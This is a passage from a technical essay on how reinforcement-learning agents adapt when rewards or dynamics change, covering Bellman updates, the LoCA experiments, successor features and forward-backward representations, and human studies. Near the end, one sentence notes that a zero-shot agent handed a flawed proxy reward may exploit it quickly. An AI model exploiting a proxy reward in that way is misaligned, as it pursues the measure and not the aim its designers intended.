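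In the first sweep, cell 1 compares two options. Leaving by the exit gives 1. Stepping right to cell 2 gives 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, because the table still lists cell 2 at 3.6. So cell 1 drops only from 4 to 3.24. But the 3.6 in cell 2 was itself nothing more than a discounted copy of the 4 that used to be in cell 1. Further along the corridor, the old values prop each other up in the same way:

| Sweep | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
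|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old table) | 2.92 | 2.62 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 2.62 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 2.36 | 2.13 | 2.36 |
| 6 | 1.91 | 2.13 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| 11 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

The values in these three cells don't change for the first three sweeps. Then the values of neighbouring cells fall alternately, because each is computed from the other, and each loses 19 per cent every second sweep. The value left over from the reward that no longer exists has to fall below the value of the real reward at the right exit. Cell 5 is correct only from sweep 11, and the whole table only from sweep 14. From sweep 4 to sweep 9, cells 4 and 6 have the same value, so an agent in cell 5 has no reason to prefer either direction.

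A rise in reward spreads much faster than a cut. If the table is correct for a left exit worth 1 and that reward rises to 4, cell 1 is correct after one sweep, cell 2 after two, and cell 5 after five, because no old value is high enough to be chosen over the new one. After the cut, an agent that resets its table to zeros also has the correct value for cell 5 after five sweeps, six fewer than an agent that keeps its old table.

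With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same cut leaves cell 5 wrong until sweep 73, because the old value has to fall by about half and each sweep takes off only about 1 per cent. The rise and the fresh start still take five sweeps. Walling up the left exit, which is a dynamics change, takes as many sweeps as cutting its reward. At a discount of 0.9, cell 5 is correct from sweep 11 in both cases.

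### The general rate

The corridor is a case of a general rule. If the next state's value is wrong by some amount, a Bellman update multiplies the error by γ, and neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can enlarge it. The largest error in the table therefore shrinks at least by the factor γ with every sweep:

largest error after k sweeps ≤ γᵏ × largest error at the start

An error of 3 is guaranteed to fall below 0.01 within 55 sweeps at a discount of 0.9 and within 568 at 0.99. The number of sweeps grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so agents that give more weight to distant rewards need more. The corridor converged faster than guaranteed because its moves always succeed, so once the real reward determines a cell's value, that value is exactly right.

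An agent doesn't have to sweep through every state in turn, though. Prioritised sweeping, which Sutton and Barto's textbook describes, keeps a list of the states whose values would change most if updated, and always updates the top one. When the left exit rises from 1 to 4, this takes 8 updates for the whole corridor, compared with 8 × 9 = 72 for full sweeps. When the exit falls from 4 to 1, it takes 35, compared with 126. The old values still have to fall step by step in this case, and setting the table to zero first reduces the 35 updates to 9.

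The reset works here because zero is below all the true values. With negative rewards, the values would have to be reset to a lower number. On a large map, a closed exit might affect only one district, so a reset would also discard many values that were still correct.

Policy iteration, another standard method, avoids the countdown. It calculates exactly what the current policy earns by solving one equation per cell, then looks for better actions. After the cut, walking left from cell 8 earns 0.48 and stepping right earns 1.8, so the policy at cell 8 switches to right in the first round. It switches at cell 7 in the second round and at cell 5 in the fourth. Each round takes more computation than a sweep, but no cell's value includes the reward that has gone. The slow countdown therefore comes from one way of solving the Bellman equation, and an agent with a reward function can use another.

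### When the agent has to find out for itself

All of this assumes that the agent knows the dynamics and the new reward, but many agents know neither. Temporal-difference (TD) learning applies the idea of a Bellman update to single experiences. After each step, the agent moves its value estimate for the state it just left part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached. Q-learning, a common version, keeps one estimate for each state-action pair.

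This is slower than sweeping for several reasons. The agent updates only the states it visits, and it moves each estimate only part of the way to its target, because a single experience may be a fluke. With a step size of one tenth, an estimate needs 22 updates to cover nine tenths of the distance to a new target, even if the target stays still. In the simplest version, information about a reward also moves back only one state per visit, so an agent that starts in the middle of the corridor needs at least five episodes before any information about an exit reaches cell 5. And if the reward at the left exit increases while the agent is in the habit of going right, the agent won't discover the change unless it explores.

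The second premise is much more plausible for such an agent than for one with a model. The later experiments separate the two cases.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

Some methods can update with little computation in a corridor, but Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) proved in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that no method can do so in the worst case.

Their problem has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Someone repeatedly makes the smallest possible change to it: they pick one action in one state and move some probability from one possible next state to another, or alter the reward there. After each change, the algorithm has to know approximately how much the best policy can earn from the start. It does not have to write out a new policy, since a single change may alter the best action almost everywhere. Even so, the average time per change is at least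 about

(S × A × H)^(1 − o(1))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as the problem grows. So the cost of absorbing one tiny change is close to the size of the entire problem. With a million states, ten actions and a hundred steps, that size is a billion.

The result assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about satisfiability problems. In these problems, one has to find true-or-false settings for n variables that meet a list of conditions. The hypothesis is that as the conditions are allowed to get longer, no method is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

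The construction behind the proof resembles a hall of lottery machines. Each machine holds its own set of tickets and dispenses one at random, and some tickets win a prize. Changing which tickets win takes only a few small edits. But the best machine is now the one whose set overlaps most with the new winning tickets, and measuring that overlap may require checking every machine again.

The theorem applies to any algorithm, including one that has no value function, so it can't show that Bellman updates are slower than something else. It is also a worst-case result. Papadimitriou and Peng say that such results are never conclusive in deep learning, where problems tend to have structure that a proof can leave out. They take the theorem as a warning sign, and suggest that agents might alternate between exploring further after a change and restarting from scratch once that stops helping. The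 corridor is a small example where restarting beats updating.

Adding an action is much easier to handle than changing one. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average computation per added action is roughly H⁵/ε³ for an accuracy of ε, regardless of the number of states. This is possible because a new option can only raise values, as with the exit that went from 1 to 4. The algorithm passes a rise on to earlier states only when it is large enough to matter, and each value can rise only a limited number of times. For the courier firm, a new bridge would be easier to handle than a closed one. The algorithm saves computation only in very large problems, since H⁵ is already ten billion when H is a hundred steps. It also gives only approximate values, and the lower bound on the computation needed for nearly exact ones is high even when actions are only ever added.

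### The hard case is a problem of reaching a goal

The details of the lower bound's proof are evidence against the third premise, that agents with goals avoid the problem. In the hard case used in the proof, only one state gives any reward. Once the agent reaches that state, it can't leave, and it collects 1 per step for the second half of the episode, H/2 in all. The reward function stays the same throughout, and the only changes are to where actions lead.

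The value of the start state is therefore H/2 times the probability of reaching the rewarding state. By the theorem, it is hard to tell whether this value is at least H/4 at some point or at most H/100 throughout. Dividing by H/2, this means it is hard to tell whether the best chance of reaching the state is at least one half at some point or at most one in fifty throughout. An agent that has no reward function and only computes its best chance of reaching a goal has to do the same work. Storing extra information about when and where it will arrive can't remove a bound that applies to every algorithm, though it may well help in problems with more convenient structure.

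A second result treats rewards and goals alike in a different setting. In *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025) study an agent that knows the rules of its world and learns from its attempts by making its value estimates consistent with the Bellman equation on the states it has visited. They combine K independent puzzles into one. The agent must make the crucial first choice for every puzzle before continuing with any of them, and if one choice is wrong, the whole attempt fails.

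A failure then gives a value of 0, which doesn't show which choice was wrong. Pinon and colleagues prove that the expected number of attempts is at least 2ᴷ⁻¹, which is more than half a million for 20 puzzles. A classical solver that reasons about the logical conditions avoids this exponential growth by separating the puzzles. The proof assumes that the agent's initial guesses don't favour the right choices, and it covers only one idealised learning rule.

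They argue that the same limit applies to hindsight experience replay, which learns whether any state can be reached from any other and so gets some use out of failed attempts. This is because an agent that knows which states it reached still can't tell which early choice ruled out the solution. The difficulty is in learning from outcomes alone, whether the outcome is a reward or a state reached.

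### An experiment with two exits

Experiments can show how much experience agents need to adapt to a small change they have already seen. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed such a test in *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for "local change adaptation"). They took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers ask whether a person or a rat is planning ahead or repeating actions that were rewarded before.

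The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and uses the same rewards as the corridor. In the first phase, T1 gives 4 and T2 gives 2, and the agent trains until it reliably heads for T1 from most places. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1. In the second phase, the agent always starts in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it repeatedly sees the new reward but never visits the rest of the environment. In the third phase, it returns to the full environment, where it should now go to T2.

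An agent that can reason from what it has seen will go to T2 immediately, because it already knows the way and knows that T1 now gives a poor reward. An agent that learns only from the states it visits will not have updated its values outside the zone. The score, called the LoCA regret, counts training steps in the third phase, each weighted by the share of test runs at that point that fail to reach T2. A score of zero means that every test run reached T2 from the start of that phase.

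These are the results in a grid of 25 by 4 cells, in thousands of steps. The middle column is for agents that start on the changed task with no earlier training:

| Method | Without earlier training | After seeing the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Learned model, updates only the current state | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Learned model, full value iteration | 7.29 | 0.00 |

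Sarsa(λ) is a TD method that uses each new observation to update its value estimates for many recent steps at once. The agent in the last row learns a model and then runs value iteration, which relies on the repeated sweeps criticized in the second premise. It adapted perfectly, but it scored zero when the experimenters made its model learn ten times more slowly or added an irrelevant variable that made the state space five times larger. With a good model, Bellman updates allowed the agent to act correctly in places it had not visited since the change.

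Van Seijen and colleagues deliberately ignore computing time, so their figure of zero counts only experience. Value iteration takes little computation on a hundred cells, but nobody can sweep the whole table on a problem with billions of states, so the agent has to choose which states to update.

### Why well-known planning agents failed

MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model and plans with it, has played Atari games at the highest level. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The top of the hill was T1, and stopping at the bottom was T2. MuZero's best regret was well below Sarsa(λ)'s, at 2.24 against 7.30, but it was still above zero even though the task is far simpler than Atari.

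In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test. In their version, an agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return across the whole environment while still training only in the zone around T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from camera images, on a simulated two-joint arm that had to hold its tip over one of two targets. Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt.

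To find the causes, Wan and colleagues first compared three small agents that used tables instead of neural networks. All three had learned models and did about equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. That agent updated the values of states chosen at random from the whole environment, using a model that predicted one step ahead. The second agent updated only the value of the state it was in, and because it was stuck in the zone around T1, it never revised its values anywhere else.

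The third chose its states at random but used a model that predicted two steps ahead. Such predictions depend on the action taken in between, and the model had learned from an agent that was always heading for T1, so its predictions reflected the old policy. Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured this effect in their grid. When both models learned the task afresh, a five-step model had lower regret than a one-step model, 34.5 against 43.0. After the local change, the five-step model's regret was 34.8 and the one-step model's was only 1.7.

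The two agents that failed did worse than Sarsa(λ), which had no model. Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collecting its reward of 1, while the two failed agents, with half-revised values, mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The tied cells in the corridor between sweeps 4 and 9 would have a similar effect on an agent that had to act before its updates were complete.

DreamerV2 failed for a different reason. It trains its model on a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience. If the buffer is large, most of it still records a reward of 4 at T1 long after the reward has dropped, so the model keeps overestimating T1. If the experimenters empty the buffer when the task changes, all new experience comes from the zone around T1. The model then predicts the new reward there correctly but loses its predictions for everywhere else, including the reward of 2 at T2. This loss is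 called catastrophic forgetting, and it is common in neural networks that train on one thing after another.

The Bellman equation isn't at fault in any of these failures. An agent that sweeps with an outdated model, which still has a reward of 4 at T1, will keep going to T1. An agent with T1 as its goal would do the same if its belief about what was there was outdated.

### Repairing the agents

Wan and colleagues got one approximate method, a modified version of linear Dyna, to adapt. Dyna agents learn a model of the environment and train on steps simulated with it as well as on real ones. This agent described each state by features chosen so that learning about one state changed the predictions for only a few others. The original version of linear Dyna trained on artificial feature vectors that matched no real state, and it failed to adapt. Using feature vectors from recently visited states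 instead was enough to make it adapt almost perfectly. A version with neural networks still failed, whatever the size of its replay buffer.

A year later, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) fixed the problem for neural networks with a buffer that discards old samples only if they are close to new ones. When the agent observes a reward of 1 at T1, the buffer discards old records of a reward of 4 there but keeps records of T2 and the rest of the environment. It measures closeness with a small network that learns early in training to place two states close together if one action leads from one to the other.

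With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 samples at the end, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. On the robot arm, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 after the change. With the new buffer, it correctly predicted about 1 and retained what it had learned about T2.

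Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only rewards, that their environments were easy to explore, and that a target in the robot-arm task was on average about 25 actions away. If the dynamics also changed, the distances between states could change, and the agent would have to relearn which states are neighbours.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead divided the model into parts, one for each region with a different level of reward. When the agent detects a reward that doesn't fit, it clears the old data for that region and retrains only that part. These agents adapted much faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer. One version kept three separate models and used three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Another shared most of a single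 network between the parts and used about as much of both as the ordinary agent.

They also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one version, making the floor around T1 slippery after the change. The results were similar, but they are weaker evidence about dynamics changes than they seem. The less resource-intensive design, as Alver and colleagues describe it, freezes everything except one reward predictor after a change, so it could not have learned that the floor was slippery, and the agent could evidently do well without knowing. Closing a bridge on the only good route would be a more demanding test.

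These repairs answer the second premise only for payoff changes that are local, seen by the agent, and in small environments. They don't show that agents can adapt as quickly when the change is widespread or the route to the reward is long. Another reply is to separate predictions of where the agent will go from the rewards it will find there, as the successor representation does, so the agent can reuse those predictions when the reward function changes.

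### Errors that build up over long distances

Long routes cause a separate problem, even when the environment doesn't change. TD learning trains each state's estimate on the estimate for the next state, so small errors can add up along the route. Sweeps with an exact table and an exact model add no new errors and shrink the old ones, but a neural network keeps introducing new ones.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated the effect with a task like a combination lock. The states form a line, and each offers two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the end, with no discount. The correct action in each state is assigned at random, so the network has to memorise them all.

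They compared ordinary one-step learning with a version that used 64 steps of actual rewards before relying on an estimate:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Here Q is the estimated value of an action in a state, and n is 64. The correct answers are the same for both versions, but the 64-step version passes estimates along 64 times less often. As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step version's performance fell faster, and its value estimates had larger errors.

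Length matters because errors add up across links. If every link adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total is about 41 over 4,096 links but only 0.64 over 64. In the first state of the lock, choosing the wrong action adds only one step, so an error of more than 1 that affects one action and not the other is enough to make the agent choose wrongly.

Park and colleagues found signs of the same thing in harder tasks. They trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behaviour, with up to a billion steps for each environment. A simulated robot arm had to rearrange up to eight cubes or solve a button puzzle, and a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and none made any progress on the eight-cube task. Networks up to 35 times larger helped in some tasks but not enough to master them. Using several steps of actual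 rewards improved results substantially, and a method that also split long tasks into shorter ones generally did best.

This is better evidence for the second premise than the corridor is, because no reordering of updates removes the problem. But all of these tasks are goal-conditioned, and the only signal is whether the agent has reached its goal, such as an arrangement of cubes. An agent that learns to reach goals by passing estimates from state to state still needs the same long chain of updates. In the giant maze, a method without TD learning did much better than those with it, which suggests that the learning rule matters more than whether the designer calls the target a reward or a goal. Divide-and-conquer value learning also shortens the chain, by estimating a long journey from two shorter ones.

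Updating over more steps at a time also has a drawback. The rewards in a multi-step return depend on the actions actually taken, so if the data comes from a different or outdated policy, the return describes that policy. The five-step model in the LoCA experiments had this weakness. Its longer lookahead helped it learn the task faster but also kept it from abandoning the old route.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can also discard information the agent needs. If a method learns only from stretches of fixed length, good and bad policies may look identical, even with unlimited data and no randomness in the environment. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, each followed by a row of ten empty rooms, with a prize at the end of only one row. A learner that scores five-step stretches finds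 no reward behind either door, so it can't tell which is better. The paper presents this as a limit on when shortening the horizon is safe, while acknowledging that the technique often helps in practice.

An agent with a learned model can avoid the outdated actions by simulating several steps of its current policy and learning from the predicted rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes this as a way to deal with accumulated error, but notes that methods working from fixed data often have to keep the simulations short or the value estimates conservative. The model's own errors can also build up over a long simulation.

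## Storing predictions separately from rewards

When the reward at the corridor's left exit drops from 4 to 1, an agent that always walks left from cell 5 still reaches that exit on the fifth step. An agent that stores its predictions of where it will go separately from the rewards can therefore keep the predictions and put in the new rewards. This is the main way to answer the second premise while keeping the reward function.

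### The successor representation

The idea comes from Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), which proposed that a learner should treat two states as similar if similar states tend to follow them. To make this exact, fix a policy and write P(s, s′) for the probability that it takes the agent from s to s′ in one step. Write r(s) for the reward the agent expects from that step. The expected reward t steps later is then the entry for s in Pᵗr, so the values of all the states are

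V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bracket is the successor representation, M. Its entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying the series by γP gives the same series without its first term, so γPM = M − I. Rearranging gives

M = (I − γP)⁻¹ and V = M r

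After a payoff change, the agent replaces r and multiplies once.

For the policy "always left" in the corridor, the row of M for cell 5 is the policy's occupancy measure from that cell. Its entries decrease from 1 for cell 5 to 0.656 for cell 1, and are 0 for every cell to the right of cell 5. The only reward comes on the step out of cell 1, so when the reward at the left exit falls to 1, the agent changes one entry of r and computes the new value of cell 5 as 0.656 × 1 ≈ 0.66, without any Bellman updates.

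But 0.66 is the value of the old policy, and walking right would earn 1.31. The agent can't work this out from M, because the row for cell 5 has zeros for cells 6 to 9, so even a very large reward at the right exit wouldn't affect the result. It could check whether stepping right once and then walking left would be better, but that is worth only 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53, so it keeps going left.

If the agent has also stored a table for "always right", a second multiplication gives 0.656 × 2 = 1.31, and the agent turns round. When it chooses the better of the two policies in each cell, it goes left from cell 1 and right from every other cell, which is the new optimal policy. The agent can adapt this quickly only if it has stored the right policy in advance.

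### A wall between cells 7 and 8

Now leave the rewards at 1 and 2 and block the passage between cells 7 and 8, so that a robot that tries to go through stays where it is. These are the discounted visits from cell 5 under "always right":

| | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored before the wall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| True after the wall | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

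The stored table still gives 1.31 for walking right, so the robot goes right. In cell 7 the table gives 1.62 for right and 0.53 for left, so the robot pushes against the wall indefinitely and earns nothing. Walking left from cell 5 would have earned 0.66. This one wall makes 21 of the 45 non-zero entries in the "always right" table wrong.

Correcting the stored predictions brings back the original problem. The relation M = I + γPM is a Bellman equation with visits in place of rewards, so an agent can learn M by TD learning, but it must correct nine numbers per cell instead of one. When the agent bumps into the wall, it first corrects the row for cell 7. The correction then moves back only one cell per visit, as information about a reward does.

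An agent that knows exactly which state's transitions have changed can correct the whole of M with the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result in linear algebra. This takes about as much computation as a few multiplications by M. In the corridor, the correction turns the top row of the table into the bottom one, and the robot goes left. So adapting to a change in dynamics doesn't always take much computation, but the formula only corrects predictions for policies the agent already has.

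### Successor features and a library of policies

A table with an entry for every pair of states is too large for most problems. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, predicted features instead of states. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of its features, φ(s, a, s′)·w, and store the successor features ψ(s, a), the discounted sum of each feature that the agent expects after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The value of the action is then

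Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

In the corridor, two features are enough, one for entering each exit, so the agent stores two numbers for each action instead of nine. The weights change from (4, 2) to (1, 2).

To use several stored policies at once, the agent estimates the reward it would earn by taking each action and then following each stored policy, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy in every state. If the values are wrong by up to ε, it can fall short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

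It can also be much better than any of them. Suppose a third feature counts steps taken from cell 5, each such step now earns 1, and the exits give no reward. From cell 5, "always left" and "always right" each earn 1, because neither returns there. But stepping left and then following "always right" brings the agent back to cell 5 after two steps, for a total of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The agent repeats this calculation in every cell, so it moves back and forth forever and earns 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, the most any policy can.

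Barreto and colleagues also bound how far this policy can fall short of the best one for the new weights w, if the agent has already stored optimal policies for tasks with weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest stored wⱼ + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector, which is 1 in the corridor with two features. The bound matches the intuition that an agent should do well on a task if it has solved a similar one, but it is very loose. The weights (1, 2) are at a distance of 3 from (4, 2), so with a discount of 0.9 the bound only guarantees a loss of at most 60, although no policy can earn more than 2. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the agent would need a stored task whose weights are within 0.005 of the new task's.

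A more serious limit is that the features have to describe the new reward. An agent that had stored only the two exit features could not have valued steps from cell 5 at all. In principle this requirement can always be met, as Barreto and colleagues point out, because the reward function can itself be one of the features. But the agent has to learn its predictions before it knows the new reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly. That helps when the features nearly capture the reward, but if no feature distinguishes lava from grass, no choice of weights will keep the robot off the lava and on the grass.

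In their main experiment, Barreto and colleagues had an agent cross four rooms to a goal, picking up or avoiding three types of object on the way. The reward for each type changed every 20,000 steps, making 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features got more than twice the average return of another agent that also reused old policies, which got about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. This was true even when the agent had to learn its features from the first 20 tasks.

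In a second test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already specified what might matter.

### One representation for every reward

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as training an agent that performs optimally on any reward function it is given afterwards, without further training or planning. The best-known method is the forward-backward representation, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021.

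The method trains a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of d numbers, z. It also learns two functions. The backward function B(s⁺) describes a state as a destination, and the forward function F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent will go after taking action a in state s and then following policy z. Training adjusts both until

discounted visits to s⁺ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) × ρ(s⁺)

where ρ(s⁺) is how common the state is in the training data. (Some goal-reaching agents learn a closely related quantity.) Multiplying both sides by the reward and adding up over all destinations gives

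Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s⁺)B(s⁺) over the data

The reward function is now a list of d numbers, z_r, in the same form as the policy labels. In training, each policy z learns to pick the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. Given a new reward function, the agent computes z_r and follows the policy with that label, which is the best one according to its own value estimates. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates Touati and Ollivier's theorem that this policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the learned functions are exact. When payoffs change, the agent only has to compute one average over stored data, and it doesn't need to have solved a similar task before.

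*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines how far real agents fall short of this. It proves that exact functions need at least as many numbers per label as there are pairs of states and actions. That is 18 for the corridor, ten million for a problem with a million states and ten actions, and infinitely many for a robot with continuous joint angles. With fewer numbers, the error in the predicted values is arbitrarily large for some rewards, and a bigger neural network can't remove it. This is a worst case, and the rewards people care about may be easier.

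Training is also difficult because the policies depend on F, and F has to predict where those same policies lead, so each keeps changing while the other learns from it. Zheng and colleagues could not show that this process converges. Their alternative learns predictions only for the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each reward it is given. In small test problems, its errors were 100,000 times smaller. Across ten simulated control domains, two of which used camera images, it performed 24 per cent better on average.

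A single improvement is enough only if the data covers enough of the environment. If the data came from a robot that wandered, the predictions would include both exits, but data from a robot that always walked left would leave the agent with the same problem as the agent with a single stored table.

*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that covering enough of the environment takes a lot of experience. Its agent explores where its predictions are most uncertain, and learned more efficiently this way than with other exploration methods. The promise of no further training also looks optimistic. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), agents built on four zero-shot methods improved by 10 to 40 per cent after a few tens of episodes on the new task. They searched over the labels, which is much quicker than retraining the network.

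All of these agents need someone to supply the right reward function. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that the framework treats the reward as known with certainty at test time, so the agent may go to the place with the highest estimated reward and stay there. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a zero-shot agent will start to exploit it sooner than an agent that has to learn. Storing predictions separately addresses the slowness described in the second premise, but not the first premise, that the reward may no longer track the aim.

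### Zero-shot agents under new dynamics

A forward-backward agent has the same weakness as the corridor robot with its stored tables. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found that training on several environments at once doesn't fix this, because the agent averages over them (*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*).

If half the robot's data comes from the open corridor and half from the one with the wall, and the robot can't tell which is which, TD learning treats a step right from cell 7 as equally likely to move the robot on or leave it in place. It therefore values walking right from cell 5 at 1.19, although the true value is 1.31 in the open corridor and 0 in the walled one. Walking left is worth 0.66 in both, so the robot goes right in both and never gets out of the walled one.

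Bobrin and colleagues give the agent a short record of random exploration in the new environment, without rewards. In their Belief-FB method, a transformer neural network turns this record into a list of numbers that describes the dynamics, and the forward function takes this list as an extra input. A second version, Rotation-FB, also assigns each kind of dynamics its own region of the policy labels during training, so that policies for different environments interfere less.

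They tested both on dynamics that the agents had not met in training: new layouts of four rooms and of a maze, new wind directions for a walking ant, and lower friction for a robot handling objects. Higher scores are better, and the ant's scores are on a different scale:

| Method | Four rooms | Maze | Ant in wind | Low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward-backward | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
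| With a label for each training environment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| HILP, a rival zero-shot method | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

Agents that received a label for each environment (second row) did very well in the environments they had trained on, with 0.90 in the four rooms and 780 for the ant. In new environments the labels meant nothing, and these agents did worse than the ones without labels. So the agent has to work out the dynamics from what it observes.

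These agents adapt to changed dynamics without new Bellman updates, which the plain successor representation can't do. But the changes were similar in kind to those in training, which included up to 30 layouts or 16 wind directions, and the theory assumes that training covered the situations in which the test begins. Performance in the four rooms and the maze rose quickly up to about 25 training environments and then levelled off. Performance was poor when the exploration record was shorter than one episode of 100 steps. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of changes and that random exploration may not reveal enough in a more complex environment.

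### How people adapt to changed rewards and changed routes

As in the LoCA experiments, an agent that plans with a full model should adapt to any change it has seen, and one that stores only values should not. An agent with a successor representation should fall between the two, adapting to changed rewards but not to changed transitions. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people show this pattern.

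In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures and learned which one ended in a larger reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In eight games, the rewards at the end were swapped ("reward revaluation"). In another eight, the second picture of each sequence now led to the third picture of the other ("transition revaluation"). The remaining four games had no change. Finally, people rated which of the two first pictures led to more reward, although they had not seen either since the initial learning.

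Either swap reverses which first picture is better, so a perfect planner would change its ratings equally after both. People changed their ratings more after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They still changed them far more after transition revaluation than in games without a change (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). Dividing each t by the square root of 58 gives an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations for the first comparison and about 1.2 for the second.

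People might simply learn new rewards faster than new transitions. To test this, a second experiment, in which 88 people chose their way through the rooms of a castle, added "policy revaluation", where a large new reward appeared in a room that people had learned not to visit. Only a reward changed, so people who learn rewards quickly should do well. But people who rely on stored predictions should fail, because their predictions from the first room assume the old route. The corridor agent that had stored only "always left" failed for the same reason.

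The odds that people switched to the better first choice were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation (p = 0.003), and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation (p = 0.004). Policy and transition revaluation did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). Stored predictions would produce this pattern. But the odds of switching after transition revaluation were still about ten times those in the game without a change, which a pure successor representation can't explain. Momennejad and colleagues got the best fit from a mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning. In the first experiment, people also took longer to answer after transition revaluation, as would be expected if they had to make a new plan.

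A larger study has since cast doubt on the policy result. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 520 people, half of them heavy drinkers, who looked for money in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar. Among the 130 light drinkers in the apartment, reward revaluation again went much better than transition revaluation, where people did no better than chance switching (p = 0.86). But they handled policy revaluation about as well as reward revaluation (p = 0.19 for the difference), which an ordinary successor representation does not predict. They also answered faster after transition revaluation, the reverse of the earlier result.

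Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. The first, which the castle experiment seemed to rule out, is that people plan with a full model but learn rewards faster than transitions. The second is that people store predictions for wandering at random instead of for their current policy, much like a forward-backward agent that learns from a wandering robot's data. In the corridor, such a table has non-zero entries for both ends in every row, so a change at either exit affects the value of every cell. The table also leads to some mistakes. With the original rewards of 4 and 2, the agent would go right from cell 6, where going left is better, because a random wanderer takes so long to reach the far exit. The random-wandering explanation fitted people's choices somewhat better, but Musial and colleagues say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

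Both experiments are good evidence that people adapt more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions, at least in short tasks with a few pictures or rooms. They are weaker evidence for any particular way of storing predictions. They also don't favour goals over rewards as an account of human behaviour, because the best-fitting explanations all combine knowledge of what leads where with a separate estimate of what each place is worth.

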